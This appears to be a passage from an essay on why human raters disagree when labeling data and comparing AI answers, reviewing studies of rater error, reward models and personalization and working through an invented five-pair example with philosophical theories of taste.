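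But the simulated raters fit NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, and real groups are less uniform. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that differences between labels may come largely from how individuals respond to particular items, more than from raters' characteristics or the items alone. NUTMEG stops a majority from overruling a minority group, but it counts a member who sincerely disagrees with the rest of their group as a spammer. Even so, models made more accurate predictions on real data after NUTMEG had cleaned the labels.

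Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, allow each rater to have a true label of their own. They start from the way survey researchers treat a mistaken answer, as a true value plus an error, and split the error into parts. For rater i, item j and occasion t, the tendency to give the correct label is

μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j is the item's difficulty for everyone, ρ_i is the rater's lasting habits or lack of expertise, and σ_ijt is passing conditions such as tiredness. Another function turns the total into a probability. If nearly everybody misjudges a misleading claim about coffee and depression, the error comes from the item. If one rater always gets medical claims wrong, it comes from the rater. If someone knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is but once marks this false, it comes from the situation.

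For subjective tasks, one model replaces μ_j, the truth about item j that all raters share, with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is rater i's stable interpretation of that item. Two raters may then give different answers every time they are asked whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, without either making an error. Each rater's truth works much like a perspective in Kölbel's theory, and it leaves the same doubt about whether the two raters really disagree.

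Chew and colleagues fitted the model to VariErr with two definitions of error. Under the shared-truth definition, a label is an error if it differs from the consensus, the label whose explanations received the most approvals. Under the individual definition, a label is an error if the rater later rejects their own explanation for it. The table shows how much the tendency to err varied with each factor, as a standard deviation.

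| Source of variation | Departing from the consensus | Rejecting one's own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Rater | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Situation | 0.22 | not estimated |

Chew and colleagues found that error depended most on the item when measured against the consensus, and most on the rater when measured against the rater's own later judgment. On ambiguous items, raters' odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher, but their odds of rejecting their own explanation were about a third lower. Chew and colleagues infer that raters found their choices on these items coherent even when others disagreed, and that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one.

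The figures support this less firmly than they appear to. The two columns concern different kinds of error, so they cannot show which view of truth fits the data better. The large variation between raters may only mean that some of the four raters judged their own work more harshly than others did. The ninefold difference results partly from the definitions, because an item counted as ambiguous if raters had accepted more than one label for it. The figure for the situation comes from scoring the same label in two ways, one of which also took the explanation into account, and not from asking anyone twice on different days.

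The researchers also looked at which raters approved which explanations. They had predicted that individual truths would produce much larger differences between the writers of the explanations, and between particular pairs of writer and judge, than between items. The variance was 0.94 between items, but only 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between writers. It was largest between judges, at 1.16, which mainly shows that some people approve explanations more readily than others. The variance between pairs does suggest that some raters understood each other better than chance would explain, but by the researchers' own test the items mattered more.

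Chew and colleagues say their method provides evidence of human label variation, not proof. Two raters might regularly agree because they share a shortcut, such as choosing "entailment" when the sentences have many words in common. Two groups might regularly differ because one is made up of specialists and the other of novices. For future projects, they recommend having all raters label the same items, asking them again later, and recording information about the raters. Asking again should help expose lapses of attention, since a distracted rater will often answer differently the next time. It won't expose a shared shortcut, which gives the same wrong answer every time, so someone also has to examine the raters' reasons.

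## Disagreement in preference ratings of AI outputs, 2024 to 2026

People who label sentence pairs work from definitions of the labels, but raters who compare chatbot answers must decide which is better, and they often disagree. Zhang and colleagues studied this disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters said which of two answers they preferred and by how much. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the higher score to show the preferred answer. They counted a pair as split if raters favored different answers, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters split on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

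### Why raters split

Zhang and colleagues read 100 split pairs from each collection and listed ten causes of disagreement. The table gives the percentage of split pairs in which they found each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Does "pretend you are a postgresql server" ask for a description or an imitation? | 20 | 22 |
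| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38 | 44 |
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14 | 22 |
| Complexity | How technically to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16 | 0 |
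| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4 | 4 |
| Refusing or complying | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5 | 4 |
| Two ways of refusing | How to respond to a prejudiced question | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in an answer | False statements about an algorithm | 14 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most splits come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. The last row covers pairs where an answer contained an error that some raters missed or took less seriously than others, so even that row is not a count of careless raters. A rater who misses a false statement has a procedural fault, but two raters who both notice it may still differ over how much it matters.

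The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters for their reasons, as the VariErr project did. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length is an obvious explanation for a split, but the raters may have had other reasons. When three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

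Many of these splits may not be disagreements in Kölbel's sense. MultiPref's raters said which answer they preferred, and "I prefer the short one" doesn't contradict "I prefer the long one." HelpSteer2's raters judged how helpful an answer was, which comes closer to a claim that another rater could deny. In splits over refusals, a rater who thinks a chatbot should not explain how to hit a dog is probably expressing more than a taste in answers.

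### What reward models do with split pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each collection and tested them on 500 unseen pairs. One model learned from HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, merged across raters. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when the raters agreed and by 1.22 when they split. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, so the model favored one answer almost as strongly as when the raters agreed.

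They also tested whether a small gap between a model's scores for two responses could reveal that raters were split over them. Given one split pair and one agreed pair, guessing would identify the split pair half the time. The standard models did so 40 to 49 percent of the time, even when trained on each rater's verdict separately.

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which have the same problem. On MultiPref, a language model picked a winner in 74 percent of pairs on which human raters disagreed and 73 percent of pairs on which they agreed. When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the model favored the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. A developer might reasonably decide that a chatbot should refuse whenever people are divided about a request, but the chatbot would lose points on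 such a test for following that policy.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Zhang and colleagues assume that the raters already had preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. Later psychologists found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever the question brings to mind.

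Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in PRISM, a collection in which people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases where one person had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these by what could explain the difference:

- In 25 cases, they could see no basis for a preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
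- In 14 cases, the person seemed to have constructed a preference each time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from one rater, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- In four cases, the person seemed to have misread the answer or misunderstood the task, for example by giving 91 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.
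- In one case, the person seemed to have a real opinion that was not yet settled.

A person whose scores for a greeting range from 10 to 100 would fail Wright's condition that reactions be stable. But the 44 cases are weak evidence about raters in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose them for being inconsistent. Their estimates of how often raters are inconsistent also differ widely. For near-identical prompts in PRISM, the main text reports 136 conflicts among 683 pairs of scores (20 percent), while an appendix reports about 24,000 among 44,000 (55 percent).

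### How removing raters changed the verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects what a group decides. They used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests were, from 0 to 100. Since nobody rated the same request twice, they needed an indirect measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept a label only if all three models chose it. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

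inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

where the random sets contain as many scores as the theme does. Suppose a rater's scores for privacy requests have a variance of 400, and random sets of the same size have an average variance of 800. The ratio is 0.5, so this rater scores privacy requests more alike than requests in general. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary.

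Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

That figure may be too high. The appendix counts 17 flipped requests when only the more consistent raters vote, and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. Together they make 28 of the 150 requests, almost exactly the reported percentage. If the figure combines both counts, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11 percent of requests. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts on borderline requests, and the simulation doesn't show how many.

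Raters can also raise the ratio without contradicting themselves. A rater who gives 5 to a question about choosing a password and 95 to a request for help with stalking has good reason to score the two privacy requests differently, but the difference raises the ratio. A rater who gives both 90 because they concern privacy looks consistent. This may partly explain why the raters classed as consistent were harsher. The result shows that the choice of raters can change a verdict, but not that the removed raters had no real opinions.

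Asking people to rate some items twice would be a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, which adds little to the cost. They acknowledge that raters can be consistent while answering different questions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may score an item the same way both times.

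### Choosing between two acceptable answers

A rater may also have no strong preference because both answers are good enough, which a forced choice hides. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three answers to each prompt, each on its own, as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, most of them on topics on which Malaysians of different backgrounds might disagree. On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one acceptable answer.

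Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Someone can accept both dates, since the question can be about either event. If two raters had to choose one date and chose differently, they would appear to disagree without contradicting each other.

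The participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 percent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the observed 79 percent. The 79 percent figure therefore shows that the participants were lenient, but not that they shared a view of which answers were valid. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some defended the discarded answers on coherent local or practical grounds.

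The study also shows that choosing a single winner can be arbitrary. The second answer in each set received 220 acceptances in total and the first received 212, but the first won on 57 prompts and the second on only 36. Ties are common with three judges per answer, and the tie-breaking rule seems to have favored the first answer.

### One reward, a spread of rewards or a model per person

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), Sina Fazelpour and Will Fleisher argue that suppressing disagreement without good reason can cause ethical harm and undermine what developers learn. Developers who accept this argument still have to decide what to do with conflicting ratings when they train a model.

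The simplest change is to keep one reward per answer but train it on the proportion of raters who chose each answer instead of on the majority's choice. The gap between two answers' rewards then shrinks when raters split. But a single number per answer can't distinguish a pair that raters are indifferent between from a pair where half the raters love one answer and half love the other, because the best-fitting gap is zero in both cases.

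A variance-aware reward model gives each answer an average reward r and a spread s. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use the formula

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They point out that votes between pairs can't determine the spread. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, A wins 76 percent of the time. If the averages are 2 and 0 and both spreads are 2, A also wins 76 percent of the time. No number of votes would show which description is right.

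Fang and colleagues' solution is to add judgments of single answers against two fixed bars. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84 percent chance of clearing the lower bar and a 16 percent chance of clearing the higher one, its average reward is 0 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 percent, the average is still 0, but the spread is 2. They trained models on HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A model with one reward per answer was right 79.4 percent of the time, and one with a spread but no bars was right 78.7 percent. Models with both a spread and bars scored between 79.9 and 83.8 percent, depending on the source of the extra judgments.

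Those judgments came from existing reward models and language models, not from groups of people. A single judge's score for an answer doesn't show whether people are divided over it, so the learned spread may partly reflect how hard the scores were to predict. The RewardBench results don't settle this, because the benchmark tests only whether a model picks the right winner. Zhang and colleagues tested their own models with spreads more directly. Given one pair of answers that people were divided over and one that they agreed on, the models identified the divisive pair 58 to 65 percent of the time, which is better than the standard models but far from reliable.

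Fang and colleagues got better results when they ranked answers by a low quantile of the reward, which penalizes answers whose rewards have a large spread. At the tenth percentile, an answer with an average of 0 scores −1.28 if its spread is 1 and −2.56 if its spread is 2. If the spread measures how far people differ, a chatbot trained on this rule would avoid poems that some people love and others hate. The rule might be sensible for medical advice, but for poetry it suppresses the differences in taste that the model was supposed to record. Another model judged these results by giving each answer one score, so a poem could get no credit for delighting a minority.

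Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn what each person prefers. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, a model trained on the combined ratings will serve the 40 percent badly. It will serve someone in the minority on length, formality and detail badly on all three. A personal model could adapt to such a user without making answers worse for the majority. This would not require a full copy of the model for each user, since developers can store a small set of adjustments per user or put the user's preferences in the prompt.

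Gârbacea replies to several objections, including that personal models could manipulate people or only tell them what they want to hear, and that society needs shared standards to hold AI systems to account. Gârbacea therefore proposes that style, tone, length and format may vary with the user, while factual accuracy and safety must be the same for everyone. Topics that involve values fall in between and need safeguards such as user control. This division roughly follows Wright's contrast between disputes of inclination and disputes of fact, and it fits most of the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. Refusals are the difficult case, because whether a chatbot should help with a risky request affects people other than the user. Somebody must still set one rule for everyone in these cases, where the stakes are highest, so the problem of combining people's views remains.

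Personal models also need stable preferences to learn. Gârbacea accepts that some preferences change with mood and context, but argues that better models can learn which ones are stable. That works for someone who wants short answers at work and long ones at home, but not for the person who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100, because a model of that person would learn noise. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine or personalize them.

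### Expert taste in research proposals

Length and tone are fairly clear cases of taste. Research judgment is harder to classify, because a person who calls a proposal promising is partly predicting whether it will work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well language models predict such judgments. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

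Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards, but agreement was 68 percent when researchers reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77 percent of the time.

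The discussions revealed both mistakes and differences of opinion. Some researchers had misread a proposal, a procedural fault that rereading can correct. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work, a question that has an answer, though nobody could know it without doing the research. The researchers may also have differed over which problems matter most, which is closer to a difference in values. The scores combine all of these. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals written for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

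The best language model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and the others ranged down to about 41 percent. Guessing on so few pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, but the models were not simply guessing. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have got only about a quarter right on the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told the human researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, and the models saw these instructions but often judged by that standard anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the apparent difference in taste therefore came from the models' failure to apply the same standard as the researchers.

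Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. These scores measure agreement with ten experts in the same field, who may share its assumptions. Carrying out some of the proposals could show whether the experts' favorites lead to better results, and so how much of their agreement reflects knowledge rather than shared taste.

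## Sorting rater disagreements: a worked case

Scores like those for the research proposals don't show a developer why the raters gave them. To find out what different checks can detect, we can start with examples where we already know why the raters disagree. In this invented case, 100 raters judge each of five pairs of AI answers, and each time 60 say answer X is better and 40 say answer Y is.

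- A wrong sum: a user asks for the total of three bills, $48.70, $36.85 and $17.95. X gives $103.50, which is right. Y gives $102.50 but has a neater layout.
- A false citation: a user asks when the first underground railway opened. Both answers say London, 1863. X also cites a book that doesn't exist. The 60 raters who choose X like having a source and don't check it. The other 40 search for the book and can't find it.
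- An ambiguous request: a user asks how hot it gets in Georgia in July. X describes the US state and Y describes the country.
- A joke: a user asks for a joke about a snail. In X, two tortoises mug a snail, who tells the police that it all happened so fast. In Y, a snail on a ship is a snailor.
- A short answer and a detailed one: a user asks how to keep basil alive indoors. X is two sentences long and Y fills a page. Both are accurate.

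A majority vote would make X the gold label for every pair. That is right for the sum, but it rewards the false citation, leaves out one meaning of "Georgia" and discards 40 raters' tastes in jokes and length. Training a reward model on the proportions instead wouldn't distinguish the pairs either, because they all split 60–40.

### Three tests

The developer can ask the raters again, give them information they lacked, or state the question more precisely. Suppose three panels of 100 raters each split 60–40 on every pair, and each panel takes a different test, so that no test affects another.

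The first panel sees the same pairs two weeks later with the answers in reverse order. The second panel sees the sum worked out, a library search that fails to find the book, a message in which the user mentions a flight to Tbilisi, an explanation of both jokes, and a note that the user is reading on a phone while repotting the basil. The third panel gets a separate question for each pair: which total is correct, which answer is more accurate, which answer is right about the US state, which joke amused you more, and which answer would you rather receive. The results, also invented, are:

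| Pair | Asked again: raters who repeat their choice | Given information: votes for X–Y | Asked precisely: votes for X–Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 85 | 99–1 | 92–8 |
| Citation | 96 | 5–95 | 61–39 |
| Georgia | 93 | 2–98 | 99–1 |
| Joke | 88 | 59–41 | 60–40 |
| Basil | 90 | 85–15 | 60–40 |

The disagreement over the sum is like the one over the tip on the restaurant bill. Raters who see the working choose X, as do most raters who have to say which total is correct. This suggests that many of those who chose Y judged the layout without adding up the bills. The raters who split over Georgia had different places in mind and weren't disagreeing about the weather. Nearly all of them accept Y when the user is flying to Tbilisi and X when the question names the US state. Similarly, workers in the AmbiEnt study agreed once they saw each reading spelled out.

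Asking a more precise question doesn't settle the disagreement over the citation, because raters who trust the book still think X is the more accurate answer. They need to see the result of the library search. Giving raters information about the user resolves most of the disagreement over basil, which means many of them had been imagining different users. None of the tests makes much difference to the disagreement over the joke.

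The tests detect different causes, so a developer needs more than one of them. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) similarly measures ambiguity and disagreement separately, and it uses more context to address ambiguity and discussion to address disagreement.

### The arithmetic of asking again

A 60–40 split over the joke could arise in two very different ways. Perhaps 60 raters always prefer the mugging and 40 always prefer the snailor. Every rater then agrees with themselves 100 percent of the time. Two raters picked at random both choose X with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both choose Y with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so they agree about

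0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52,

or 52 percent of the time. Alternatively, nobody has a settled preference, and every rater chooses X with probability 0.6 on each occasion. Two raters still agree 52 percent of the time, but now a rater asked twice also agrees with themselves only 52 percent of the time.

| | Fixed tastes | No settled preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A rater agrees with themselves | 100% | 52% |
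| Two random raters agree | about 52% | 52% |
| One model that always chooses X satisfies | 60% | 60% |
| A personal model for each rater satisfies | 100% | 60% |

Personal models are worth building in the first case but useless in the second, where the best guess for every rater is X and that guess is wrong 40 percent of the time. The first round of votes looks the same in both cases, so the only way to distinguish them is to ask the same raters the same questions again.

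Real raters will usually fall somewhere in between. In the invented batch, 88 raters repeated their choice of joke. That is what we would expect if 75 raters had fixed tastes and 25 had none, since 75 + 0.52 × 25 = 88. Personal models would then satisfy 75 + 0.6 × 25 = 90 raters. The general rule for the fixed share is

(agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / (1 − agreement with others).

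In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) collected both figures. They chose 50 items from each of four language tasks, all with high disagreement in the original labels, and had 16 online workers label them twice, two weeks apart. On average, workers agreed with themselves 74.2 percent of the time and with each other 66.7 percent of the time. By the rule above, this is as if only about 23 percent of the answers were fixed. Models of these particular workers would have had little to learn, though the result might be different for items that people find easier.

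Stability also depends on the scale and the delay. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI responses were, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which raters became less consistent as the delay grew. Raters can answer from memory after a short delay, but their tastes may change over a long one. Jokes are also less funny the second time.

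Repeating the question once reveals little about an individual rater. A rater with no preference will choose the same joke both times 52 percent of the time, and four times in a row about 16 percent of the time.

### Stable answers can be wrong

The false citation produced the most stable votes in the batch, because raters who don't check sources still don't check them two weeks later and choose X again.

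Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that stable splits, where raters disagree with each other but each is consistent, probably reflect varied perspectives that may be equally valid. When raters are inconsistent as well, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. Under this scheme, the citation would count as a matter of perspective. Their own data didn't support the scheme either. Two researchers classed the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes had no significant relation to how stable the workers' answers were or how much the workers agreed. The researchers also found the classes hard to apply, and their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.47 on one task to 0.02 on another.

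A rater could realistically miss a bad citation. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on AI answers that draw on web searches, found that users favored answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). People don't always overlook the difference, since users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Replacing people with language models wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The AI judges studied in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) couldn't look up the cited works.

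Errors of other kinds are easy to miss too. In Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors, one section at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5 searched the same answers. Medical experts or fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the raters had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Individual raters had caught only about 20 percent of the errors the reviewers confirmed.

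Raters could be unanimous and still be wrong. Of the 1,741 sections that several raters had judged and agreed contained a claim, the raters unanimously found an error in only six. Judged against the unanimous ratings, only 2 percent of GPT-5's warnings were correct. After the review, the figure was 90 percent. The review may overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because its warnings helped decide which sections the reviewers saw and the reviewers read its comments. But a developer who trusted the unanimous ratings would have rejected a useful tool.

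Cecil and Freedman told raters that checking references was not part of the task. A rater who follows such instructions and trusts the book about the underground has a false belief but no procedural fault, like the juror whom the witnesses deceived. The label is equally misleading to a developer whether or not the rater is to blame.

### Changed answers need not correct a mistake

In the invented batch, 95 raters chose Y after seeing that a library search couldn't find the book. This was a correction, because the book doesn't exist. But people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model anchored online workers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task. If workers move from one acceptable label to another because a program suggested it, they haven't discovered a mistake.

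Rewording a request can be enough to change a rater's harm score substantially. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. At least one of the two reactor scores looks wrong, but we can't tell which from the change alone.

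Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, separated the effect of reasons from the effect of being asked again. Online workers judged whether sentences said that a person had lived or died in a place, a question with official answers. Some workers reconsidered their labels on their own, some did so after seeing how others had voted, and some discussed the case in groups of two or three. Only discussion made the labels more accurate. The other two groups had just 26 and 24 workers, so a small benefit in either could have gone unnoticed.

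The developer can copy this design by telling a fourth panel only that most raters preferred the other answer. If 20 raters then switch to the other joke, they have yielded to pressure, and pressure may also explain about 20 of the switches over the citation. It also helps to give raters evidence they can check, such as the library's catalog, and not just a verdict.

### What "helpful" can hide

Many projects ask for one overall score, such as how helpful an answer is. Suppose the detailed answer about basil wrongly tells the user to keep the pot standing in water, which rots the roots. Ana likes short answers and Bo likes detailed ones, and neither notices the mistake. Each marks the answer out of 5 for accuracy and for style, and the average of the two marks is that rater's helpfulness score.

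| | Short answer: accuracy, style | Helpful | Detailed answer: accuracy, style | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 4 | 4.5 | 5, 2 | 3.5 |
| Bo | 5, 2 | 3.5 | 5, 5 | 5 |
| Ana, after learning of the mistake | 5, 4 | 4.5 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Bo, after learning of the mistake | 5, 2 | 3.5 | 2, 5 | 3.5 |

At first Ana and Bo seem to differ only in taste. Once they know about the mistake, Bo no longer prefers the detailed answer, though Bo's taste hasn't changed. If the project records only the overall scores, nobody can see that both raters misjudged the accuracy. Neither asking them again nor training a personal model would help, because the model would learn to give Bo long answers whether or not they were true.

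Cecil and Freedman found the same thing in real ratings. Their raters first scored the accuracy of each whole answer from 1 to 3. Most answers with at least three sections and the highest possible average score still had an error in at least one section. Errors are even harder to detect from an overall helpfulness score, which also depends on qualities other than accuracy.

The remedy is to break accuracy into small questions and ask about style afterwards. Separating the two also makes sense of the five raters who still prefer X, the answer with the false citation. They may know that its source doesn't exist but think it reads better.

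### The joke and Wright's defeaters

The joke is the best candidate for a faultless disagreement. Wright's four defeaters help determine which raters may say that one joke is funnier and which may say only that it amused them more.

The 12 raters who changed their choice lack a stable preference, and about 13 others probably lack one too but repeated their choice by luck. If further repeats identified all 25, the remaining 75 would split 45 to 30, which is still 60–40. So removing the undecided raters doesn't settle which joke is funnier.

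Typicality applies to a rater who has read 300 jokes that day and no longer laughs at any of them. That rater could try again after a rest. Robustness might apply if the user had just been mugged, since raters might then stop calling X funny. Or they might say that it is funny but unkind to send. As with foie gras, it isn't clear that a moral objection defeats the claim about taste, so the developer should ask about suitability separately.

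The community defeater is the hardest to apply because Wright sets no threshold for it. If opposition from 40 percent of raters is enough to defeat a claim, nobody on the panel may claim more than their own amusement. If it takes 90 percent, both sides may keep their claims. A developer who uses this defeater has to choose the threshold.

### Published procedures

Several research groups have published ways of handling conflicting labels. They differ mainly in whether they expect a conflict to have a solution.

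Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, hold that disagreement is a sign of a badly designed or described task, unless the researchers set out to collect different viewpoints. Their procedure has six steps: plan the research, write the task and guidelines, agree on the key concepts, label independently, compare the labels, and resolve each conflict. In the last step, the raters trace every conflict to an unclear task, unequal expertise, inconsistent labeling, different interpretations of a passage or a simple slip. They then return to whichever earlier step went wrong.

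Oortwijn and colleagues used the last part of this procedure on labels for articles about the history of philosophy. The initial kappa was about 0.71, and the raters eventually resolved every conflict. They attributed 62 percent of the conflicts to inconsistent labeling, 21 percent to unclear guidelines, 10 percent to unequal expertise and 7 percent to slips. Full agreement doesn't prove the final labels were right, and these raters were academics who could discuss each case at length. But the procedure would work well for the sum, the citation and Georgia. The team also advises against letting a majority or an appointed judge force a decision, and recommends a label for ambiguous items.

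They would handle the joke by writing a perspective into the task, for example by asking which joke a ten-year-old would find funnier. Raters might then agree, but they would be predicting a child's reaction instead of reporting their own. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) warn about strict definitions. Researchers who wanted high agreement about violence on television ended up grouping *America's Funniest Home Videos* with the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

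Kraus and Kroll sort tasks before deciding what to do with disagreement. Counting words has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Saying what an image shows allows some reasonable disagreement. Identifying sexist language draws on raters' own experience and beliefs, so the differences are worth keeping once clear instructions and training have reduced the mistakes. But "Which answer is better?" belongs to a different category for each pair in the invented batch. Wright's cognitive command is similarly hard to apply, because it is a claim about whole areas of discourse and raters vote on single items.

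Schaekermann and colleagues let raters decide case by case whether a dispute could be resolved. Groups of workers discussed disputed items in two rounds, and then each worker privately chose a label or the option "irresolvable". Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members attributed the dispute to personal taste, fuzzy definitions or contradictory evidence. Yet disputes in the supposedly subjective task, judging whether a product review was sarcastic, were no harder to resolve than disputes over where people had lived or died. This supports sorting individual items rather than whole tasks.

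Agreement in such discussions may not always be sincere. The workers could earn a bonus if everyone in the group chose the right answer, which gave them a reason to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues also cite research in which people aligned their opinions for reasons ranging from real consensus to appeasement. The option "irresolvable" may be the most useful part of the procedure for the joke.

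It takes less work to clarify the instructions first and treat any remaining disagreement as real. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), raters labeled about 50 trial items, the researchers revised the guidelines, and five raters then labeled each item. All five gave different labels only about 1 percent of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the guidelines were clear. This evidence is weak, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4 percent of the time. Clear guidelines also wouldn't have helped anyone notice the missing book.

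### What to record

Realists, contextualists and relativists about taste can agree about three of the five pairs: $103.50 is the right total, the book doesn't exist, and X and Y are each right about a different Georgia. None of these theories requires a developer to treat a wrong sum as a matter of perspective. All three camps could also say that it would have been better to ask the user which Georgia they meant.

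They can also agree about the basil if the question is "Which answer would you rather receive?" Preferences don't contradict each other, so the developer should record each rater's choice. If the question is which answer suits a user who is busy repotting a plant, there may be a right answer, which the developer could find by watching what such users do.

They differ over "X is the funnier joke":

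| | What the 60–40 split means | What to record | If a rater later changes sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | One side is wrong, perhaps blamelessly | One claim whose answer is unknown, with the votes as possible evidence | At least one of the two votes was wrong |
| Contextualist | Each rater may be right about a different claim | "Funnier to this rater" or "funnier to this group" | Both votes may have been true when the rater gave them |
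| Relativist | The raters contradict each other, and each may be right by their own taste | One claim, with each rater's verdict on it | The old vote was proper at the time, but the rater should now withdraw it |

The realist has the most trouble using the votes, because 60 votes are evidence that X is funnier only if people's amusement tracks some further fact about jokes. Wright asked defenders of a faculty of humor to explain how it does. The contextualist has to decide whose taste a label describes. If "funnier" means funnier to the panel as a whole, the 40 raters who said otherwise may be wrong about the panel. On MacFarlane's relativism, a developer who writes "X is funnier" in the data is judging by the developer's own taste, so it is safer to write that rater 17 judged X funnier.

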